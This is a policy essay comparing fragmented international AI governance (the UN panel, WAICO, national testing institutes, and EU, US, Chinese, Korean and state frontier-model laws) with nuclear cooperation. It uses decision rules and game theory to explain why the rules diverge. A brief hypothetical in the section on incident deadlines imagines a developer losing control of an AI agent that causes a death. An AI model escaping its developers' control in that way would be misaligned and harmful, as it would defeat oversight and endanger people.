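# Fragmented AI governance and the record of international nuclear cooperation

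## How AI and nuclear technology are governed internationally

Nearly all countries use artificial intelligence (AI), but only a few build it. Governments try to manage it through their own laws, treaties, organisations and informal agreements, with no central authority. Since about 2023, they have also started several international bodies, some of which are rivals.

Nuclear governance is older and firmer than AI governance. Governments that distrusted one another built it over several decades around an agency and a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, sets safety standards and inspects nuclear facilities. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, commits all but five of its members to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament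 talks.

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for "superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. Klein and Patrick (2024) wrote in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that the search for a single institution had faded within a year of the proposal. They judged that one body could not handle AI because the problems were too varied and the great powers too much at odds.

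### Fragmentation, regime complexes and harmonisation

Governance is fragmented when several bodies and sets of rules cover the same activity without a common authority, and overlap, conflict or leave gaps. For example, nobody is responsible for reconciling the rules for a chatbot offered in both Paris and Shanghai. The company that offers it must satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which aims to protect fundamental rights, and 2023 Chinese measures that restrict content about subverting state power.

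A regime complex is a group of partly overlapping international institutions that work on one subject, none of which has authority over the others. Klein and Patrick give the example of climate change, which is handled by the UN climate convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the Green Climate Fund, the World Bank and a coalition of large cities. This arrangement lets governments choose a different membership for each problem and start work without waiting years for a treaty. But Klein and Patrick also see two drawbacks. Without a coordinator, the institutions duplicate some work and leave gaps elsewhere. And a government that dislikes one forum can turn to a friendlier one or found a competitor, which they think is especially likely between the United States and China.

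Harmonisation means making different countries' rules the same, or close enough that meeting one set meets the others. For example, the IAEA has published model regulations for transporting radioactive material since 1961, and most countries have copied them into national law. A firm that packs medical isotopes to the IAEA standard can therefore generally ship them across several borders without repacking.

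Governments can also cooperate while keeping different rules. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the Asia Society's account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describe a session where speakers argued for this approach. They proposed that governments use a common vocabulary for AI incidents, share tests, and accept one another's test results. The model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies agreed on how their ships should behave near each other while remaining adversaries.

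### Safeguards, safety and security

At a nuclear power station with a pool of spent fuel, the government might secretly extract plutonium from the fuel for a bomb, the pool might lose its cooling water, or a thief or saboteur might get past the fence. Nuclear law treats these as separate problems, with separate agreements and largely separate experts.

The IAEA uses safeguards to check that states do not divert declared peaceful nuclear material to weapons or hide other nuclear material. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and unintentional radiation harm, and the main duties fall on the plant's operator and the national regulator. Nuclear security means preventing theft and sabotage by people who are not acting for the state, including the plant's own employees.

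International authority over nuclear technology varies greatly by task. IAEA inspectors enter plants and check records of nuclear material under binding safeguards agreements. IAEA safety review teams visit when a government invites them, and they give advice. Governments share the least about security, because a description of a plant's guards and locks would help a thief. A call for "an IAEA for AI" could therefore mean inspectors who catch cheating governments, or only engineers who share information about accidents.

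Language adds to the confusion because Chinese uses one everyday word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Contacts close to China's regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in AI meant, in practice, security and control of information. An American and a Chinese official can therefore agree that AI must be safe but mean quite different things.

### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

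The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, neither of which makes rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The United Nations describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a meeting where all governments, along with companies, researchers and civil society, discuss cooperation and share what has worked.

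The panel faced opposition before it had written anything. When the Secretary-General's list of 40 names for the panel came before the General Assembly in February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the 193 members did not vote.

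The American delegate gave sovereignty as the reason. She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said it should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The panel can only report on research, so her objection to regulation makes more sense if it concerns what those reports might lead to.

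Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and asked that those countries have a fair share in shaping AI governance. China's delegate wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, meaning help for poorer countries to acquire skills and infrastructure. The British delegate asked the panel's members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement. Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but abstained over the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's ties to a state-owned bank.

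The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that current safeguards (protective measures in general, not nuclear safeguards) cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also said that governments need scientific evidence to make good rules, but that if they wait for firm proof of a danger, they may be too late to prevent it.

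Five days later the Dialogue held its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI governance. Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, and he said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a training network. Graylin and colleagues note that in the more than 1,500 written submissions, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity-building.

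The session produced no binding commitments and was not designed to. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, argues that none of the UN's AI initiatives can lead to binding law and finds no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

### WAICO

Ten days after the Geneva session opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a year earlier. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. Brazil and South Africa also signed, but no major Western democracy did.

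Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, joined soon afterwards. That brought the membership to 37, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy. Sixteen members were in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belonged to the G7 or the European Union, and India was not a member. According to a Chinese estimate cited by SESEC, the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, though most of them have limited technical capabilities.

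Magliveras's article-by-article analysis of the founding agreement finds that it confines WAICO to civilian AI. The organisation is to match supply and demand for AI among its members, support training and joint research, encourage open-source development, and bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. None of its listed functions includes the authority to inspect laboratories or test models. But Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day issue binding principles without a further treaty, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore.

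A Council of all the members decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the membership, so with 29 members, 20 must attend and 14 of them could pass a decision (Magliveras says 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, which rounds up). Members pay annual dues on a scale that follows the Universal Postal Union's, and the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals.

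The WAICO agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian trade site Klerk.ru, reports 38 signatories and says the agreement takes effect on 26 November. But it names no third state that has ratified, and it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so it is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet.

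Observers disagree about whether WAICO competes with the UN or helps it. Some say China built it to set standards, and to make poorer countries dependent on Chinese technology, before the UN could agree on anything binding. Others say its programme closely matches what Guterres asked for in Geneva. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and Guterres came to Shanghai, where he called WAICO a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Graylin thinks the first view is right about intent and the second about substance. That seems fair on the evidence so far, which is mostly a founding text and some pledges. An organisation without the United States has no authority over the American companies that build many of the most capable models.

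### The network of national institutes

Several governments, including the American one, have set up institutes that test advanced AI models, and these institutes have worked together in a network since 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO.

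The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops "safety", and the work is now plainly about measurement. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance. The guidance, set out in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), advises outside testers on how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable between laboratories, and draw out a model's full abilities so that tests do not understate them.

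The guidance is useful because two institutes that test the same model in the same way can at least discuss the same results. It is also modest, since it does not require developers to submit models and does not settle what a government should do when a model performs badly.

Washington's approach to the network differs from its vote at the UN. The American standards institute, NIST (2026), hosted the San Diego meeting through its AI centre and said the centre would keep advocating American interests in the network. The United States thus takes part in a small technical group made up mostly of its allies, but objects to a body in which every country has a voice.

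Several other arrangements exist alongside these bodies, including a series of AI summits, principles from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, and a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe counts 21 signatories to the convention and one ratification, by the European Union.

### How far the two systems differ

Klein and Patrick list four jobs for the international governance of AI: building scientific understanding, setting common norms and standards, sharing the benefits, and protecting collective security. The UN panel has started on the science, the network of institutes works on testing standards, and WAICO and the UN's proposed fund are meant to share the benefits. None of these bodies has a mandate it can enforce on collective security, which would include watching for dangerous uses of AI and responding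 to them.

International nuclear cooperation is strongest in treaty membership and inspection. Nearly every state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a standing corps of inspectors with a legal right of access to declared nuclear sites in most of the world. AI has no near-universal treaty and no inspectorate. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an IAEA-style international standard for safety evaluation, which would be a step in that direction but much less than an inspectorate.

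Nuclear governance is also a regime complex by the definition above. Separate conventions cover the safety of power plants, early notification of accidents, and the physical protection of nuclear material. Supplier countries agree on export conditions through the informal Nuclear Suppliers Group, and plant operators review one another through their own association. After an accident, a victim abroad might claim compensation under the Paris Convention of 1960, the Vienna Convention of 1963, a 1997 convention, or no treaty at all, depending on where the reactor stands. The difference from AI governance is one of degree, but it is large, because many of the nuclear arrangements rely on IAEA standards or inspections and the AI bodies have no such agency to rely on.

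## How differing tolerance for risk becomes different law

Governments that read the same research can write different laws. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while France kept its own running, although both countries had the same knowledge of reactors and radiation. AI regulators also share much of their evidence. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, written for every government, covers subjects from economics and security to human rights and child safety.

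Many Chinese and American experts have similar concerns about AI, Xiao reports in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao picks out two dangers, AI-assisted cyber attacks and the misuse of biology, from the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A bill now before the US Congress would have government reviewers look for the same two dangers.

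Governments that agree about the dangers can still disagree about what to do. They differ in risk tolerance (the amount of possible harm they accept in return for a benefit) and in how much proof they want before they act.

### A simple decision rule

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to permit a new AI model. Call the benefit B, the chance of serious harm p, and the size of that harm H, with B and H in the same units. The regulator may also give harm extra weight, w. The rule is to permit the model if

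B > w × p × H.

In this illustrative example, a model has a benefit of B = 10 and a p = 1% chance of causing harm of H = 600. Nobody has measured such values for a real model. The expected harm, p × H, is 6. A regulator who counts harm and benefit equally (w = 1) permits the model, but one who counts harm double (w = 2) refuses it, because the weighted harm of 12 exceeds the benefit of 10. The two regulators agree on every fact and differ only in w. The decision changes when w passes about 1.7.

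A government might choose a high w because the harm could not be undone, or because it would fall on people who get little of the benefit. But with any w above 1, the regulator will sometimes give up a benefit larger than the expected harm it avoids.

The chance of harm is usually uncertain as well. Suppose p could be anywhere from 0.5% to 3%. A regulator who judges by the worst case uses 3%, gets an expected harm of 18, and refuses the model even at w = 1. A regulator who wants proof of danger before stepping in might use 0.5% and permit the model even at w = 2.

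| Chance of harm the regulator assumes | Weighted harm at w = 1 | Weighted harm at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (lowest) | 3: permit | 6: permit |
| 1% | 6: permit | 12: refuse |
| 3% (highest) | 18: refuse | 36: refuse |

So a regulator who weighs harm more heavily can still make the looser decision. The difference in that case is who has the burden of proof, the developer to show that the model is safe or the government to show that it is dangerous.

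Research can settle only one of these two disagreements. If new studies showed that p was 1%, the worst-case regulator with w = 1 would then permit the model, but the regulator with w = 2 would still refuse. A shared scientific panel can therefore narrow disputes about proof, but it cannot tell a government how much a death or a blackout should count against faster growth. The UN panel's warning that clear evidence may come too late also concerns proof. It is a reason to act on less evidence, but it gives little guidance on what w should be.

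The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a general rule of precaution gives no guidance, because refusal carries risks too. A regulator who blocks an AI model might also block a medicine the model would have helped to find. If the regulator judges permission by its worst outcome, it should judge refusal the same way, and then the rule forbids both. Sunstein did accept a narrower version for catastrophes. That version suits AI better, since the laws below that apply specifically to frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time) are mostly about rare and very large harms.

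### Permission with conditions

Regulators can also permit a model on conditions, and most AI law takes this form. Suppose a safety test would cost 4 and cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.4%. Expected harm would fall from 6 to 2.4, a saving of 3.6. The regulator with w = 1 would not require the test, because it costs more than it saves. The regulator with w = 2 counts the saving as 7.2, so it requires the test. The benefit after paying for the test is 6, which exceeds the weighted harm of 4.8, so this regulator permits the model too.

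The same model then goes on sale in both countries, but only one requires a test. Governments decide whether to impose each new duty in the same way, so two that both allow a product can end up with very different rulebooks.

### One model under six sets of rules

A hypothetical company with annual revenue of $10 billion plans to release a frontier model in January 2027. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, or individual arithmetic steps. Several laws use this count to define which models they cover, because a developer can estimate it before anyone tests what the model can do. The count is a crude measure of ability, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing.

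| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Duties before or at release | Deadline for reporting incidents | Main penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office |
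| United States, federal | Models above a classified level of cyber capability | None compulsory; developers may give the government access for up to 30 days | None in the order | None in the order | None; the NSA decides which models qualify |
| California | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a transparency report; large developers also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
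| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Same publications, plus registration of large developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State Attorney General and a new AI office |
| China | Generative AI services for the public that could influence opinion; no compute threshold | Security assessment and filing with the authorities | 1 to 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | Cyberspace Administration of China |
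| South Korea | Models above 10^26 operations that also meet other criteria | Assess and reduce risks, and send the results to the ministry | No fixed number of hours in the Act | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the lowest compute threshold of the six. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and South Korea. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the duties tied to these thresholds only in Europe. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold. It may argue that the model is safe enough to escape the label, but it bears the burden of proof.

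A developer of such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign the code send the AI Office a report on the model before release. They also accept deadlines for first reports of incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and must show compliance another way.

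The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed other parts of the Act. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for the company in the example. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so even the EU does not apply the strict worst-case rule, under which a model stays off the market until someone proves it safe.

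### The United States government

US federal law does not require developers to submit frontier models for review. The main federal policy on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* attributes the order to new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The administration had until then resisted most proposals that might slow AI down, and the new evidence changed its policy only on cybersecurity.

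Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), several agencies develop secret tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, decides which models are dangerous enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days (90 in an earlier plan) before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

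The NSA's threshold is based on what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger than the size of its training run. But because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot check it and other countries cannot copy it. The White House completed the wider framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could hinder the joint testing that the network of national AI institutes was set up to do.

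A voluntary review can become nearly compulsory if refusal has serious consequences. Mondaq's analysis of the order points out that a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials. That is plausible for a firm that sells to the government, but a company can still refuse without breaking the law.

The White House added a second voluntary arrangement in late September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this as a continuation of self-regulation. On 3 December the two sides set deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors and form internal teams to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls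 by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Because the commitment is voluntary, a signatory that released the example model in January would not face a federal fine for breaking it.

Congress could replace this with compulsory review. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before releasing it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. The bill, which is still in committee, compromises on the burden of proof by making developers wait for a review but letting them release the model if the government misses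 its deadline.

### California and New York

The states have gone further than the federal government in regulating AI, even as it has tried to override their laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes its main duties. All frontier developers must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk.

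Both California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In the decision rule's terms, the states set a minimum H but no acceptable p. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safety measures, publishes them, and faces a penalty if it breaks its own rules. This leaves the company much of the decision about how much risk to take. The New York State Senate bill text states the underlying idea that developers should take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

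New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment brought it close to California's law, in large part by lowering its penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment also replaced a compute test for "large" developers with California's revenue test. The two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, so developers can use one set of documents for both.

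California and New York still set different deadlines for reporting incidents. In California, a developer has 15 days to report to the Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. New York allows 72 hours. The period starts when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a company cannot wait for its own investigation to finish, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California also protects employees who report dangers, while the RAISE Act has no such provision.

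New York has also set up a more extensive system of oversight. Large developers must register, pay towards the cost of oversight, and send confidential summaries every three months about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs the system. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review the companies' frameworks. The office may also accept reports made under a federal standard that is at least as strict, or substantially equivalent. No general federal standard of that kind exists yet, but if one is adopted, a company could satisfy both governments with one report.

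Illinois and California also differ on outside audits. The Paypers reports that an Illinois law taking effect at the start of 2027 requires them. California instead passed two laws in September 2026 about who may carry out audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that companies need not have an audit, though one may reduce their legal liability. Auditors must register with the state. Nine days after signing these laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up their implementation and consider placing auditors inside frontier AI companies. He has also asked for "robust, national regulations", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

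### China

China comes closest to requiring permission before release, but it has no compute threshold. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most general-purpose chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can have a service suspended, and the most serious violations of the amended Cybersecurity Law carry fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

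Much of the assessment concerns content, including political content, so it is a poor guide to how much catastrophic risk China accepts. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could train a very dangerous model for internal use without having to file, whereas New York would require a large developer to assess the catastrophic risks of that use.

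China's reporting deadlines are the shortest of the six. Since November 2025, network operators have had four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. These rules apply to networks in general, so they would cover an AI agent that broke into a computer system but not necessarily one that gave a user dangerous biological advice.

If the company in the example were American, it might not release in China at all. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and the Chinese regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

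### South Korea

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations that also use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

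The Korean duties resemble Europe's, but the penalties are much smaller. The maximum fine is 30 million won, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the largest European fine would be roughly 15,000 times the Korean one. The ministry can also order a company to correct a violation. Even so, comparing only the duties would make the two laws look much more alike than they are.

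The six systems also respond differently to the same accident. Suppose a developer loses control of an AI agent and somebody dies. A developer that signed the European code has ten days to send a first report. New York allows three days and California fifteen, unless more people are in imminent danger. China might require a report within hours if the agent had attacked a network, while South Korea's Act doesn't specify a number of hours and the American executive order requires no report at all. A company can cope by meeting the shortest deadline everywhere, but governments have a harder problem because none of these laws requires the first authority notified to tell the other countries.

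### Does public concern predict strict law?

If laws followed the public's tolerance for risk, the most worried countries should have the strictest rules. Three large surveys allow a rough test.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *How People Around the World View AI* in October 2025. Pew surveyed about 28,000 adults in 24 countries between January and April of that year, and surveyed Americans separately. It did not survey China. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and nearly as high in Australia, Brazil and Greece. It was lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

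*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. On average, 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The share was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in rich ones. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. In the United States, 72% wanted more regulation and 29% thought existing rules were sufficient.

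In April and May 2024, the polling company Ipsos surveyed nearly 24,000 adults in 32 countries for its *AI Monitor*. It found that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of American and 36% of Dutch respondents. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, which may explain part of the gap.

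These figures do not support a simple link between public concern and strict law. The United States is at the top of Pew's list for concern but has no binding federal rules for frontier models, while South Korea is at the bottom and has a national AI law. Australia, where about half of adults were mainly concerned, decided in December 2025 to rely mostly on its existing laws. China's public is enthusiastic about AI, but filing is compulsory before release. Italy and Greece have both high concern and strict EU rules, but the same rules apply in member countries where people worry less.

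The set of cases is small, and the ranking depends on how strictness is measured. South Korea looks strict in the duties it imposes but lenient in its fines. The surveys also predate the models of 2026, so they may understate concern today.

The survey questions measure risk tolerance poorly. Someone who is "more concerned than excited" may expect little benefit, think harm likely, or give harm a high weight, which are separate parts of the decision rule. A South Korean who expects AI to bring great prosperity could give harm the same weight, w, as a worried American. Respondents may also be thinking of job losses or faked videos, while laws such as California's deal with catastrophes. Causation could also run from law to opinion, because people who believe that their government has AI under control have less reason to worry.

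Concern can also influence voters for years before it changes the law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters' clearest decisions were about data centres, which they restricted through more than 40 local and state measures. Members of both parties support bills on frontier models, but different parties will control the next Congress and the White House, so any federal law is uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster. If they do, the same public concern will lead to still more sets of rules.

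## How economic interests pull the rules apart

AI laws affect which companies reach the market first and how much they spend on tests and lawyers, so governments watch what rival governments do when writing them. They may be tempted to undercut each other with laxer rules, or they may want a common standard but disagree about whose to use. An agreement that solves one of these problems may not help with the other.

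### Undercutting and matching

Suppose governments A and B each choose strict or lax rules. Both would be better off if both were strict, because they would suffer fewer accidents. But if only one is lax, it attracts the other's investment. The tables below use illustrative numbers, with A's gain first and B's second.

| Undercutting | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
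| A is lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Government A does better with lax rules whatever government B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is strict, and 2 instead of 1 if B is lax. B is in the same position, so both choose lax rules and get 2, when they would each get 3 if both were strict. A promise to be strict is not enough, since either government gains 1 by breaking it while the other keeps it. They need a way to detect cheating and a penalty that outweighs the gain. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 2. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 10.

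Now suppose both governments want one format for labelling AI-generated images, but each prefers the format its own companies already use.

| Matching | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's standard | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses B's standard | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Once both use the same standard, either one would lower its own payoff to 1 by leaving it. They therefore only need to choose a standard, and don't need inspectors or penalties to enforce it.

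That choice may still fail if switching is expensive. B gains 1 by replacing its own standard with A's, but it will refuse if the change costs it 1.5 in new laws and equipment. Since A gains 2 when B switches, A could pay B a little over 0.5 and both would benefit. A can make that payment in the form of cheap technology or free training.

Many AI disputes involve both an incentive to set looser rules than other countries and a need to agree on common ones. A compulsory safety test delays a product, so a government can attract developers by not requiring one. With the format of the test report, the problem is mainly getting governments to use the same one.

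### Drezner's four outcomes

*All Politics Is Global*, by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, examines how such disputes end. Drezner argued there, and in a summary essay for Cato Unbound (2007), that governments of large markets write the world's rules because companies everywhere want to sell in those markets. He counted two such markets at the time, the United States and the European Union, and China is now a third.

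In Drezner's theory, the result depends on whether the large markets agree with one another and whether smaller countries want something similar.

| | Smaller countries want much the same as a large market | Smaller countries want something different |
|---|---|---|
| Large markets agree | Harmonised standards: nearly everyone follows one set of rules | Club standards: a small group sets the rules and presses others to follow |
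| Large markets disagree | Rival standards: each large market recruits followers | Sham standards: governments sign a common text that changes little |

The technical rules of the internet were harmonised because the United States and Europe gained a lot from agreement and had little to change. After the financial crises of the 1990s, rich countries wanted stricter financial rules than many developing countries did, so they set them through a small club, the Financial Stability Forum. The United States and Europe had different rules on genetically modified crops, and powerful farming, biotechnology and consumer groups had a stake in them. Neither side gave way, and the rest of the world split between them. A reviewer of the book in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) described sham standards as rules so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect.

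AI has examples of all four, but the harmonised rules are narrow. Capelouto reports in *Token diplomacy* (2026) that China led the drafting of new UN rules on automated driving and that all the major car-making powers backed them. Carmakers sell the same models in many countries, so this was largely a problem of matching rules across countries.

The G7, a group of rich democracies, has something close to a club standard in its Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers voluntarily report how they assess and reduce risks. G7 ministers reaffirmed their support for the process this year, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention it. A club standard also needs pressure on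 outsiders, and the G7 has applied little.

Rules for frontier models fall somewhere between rival standards and sham standards. The United States, the EU and China disagree about whether to require tests and what the tests should cover. Many smaller countries care more about getting access to AI than about testing it. China and the United States are both recruiting partners, but neither has yet offered them a full set of safety rules to adopt.

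### Europe delays its rules

Apart from its rules for frontier models, the EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect, postponing them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts.

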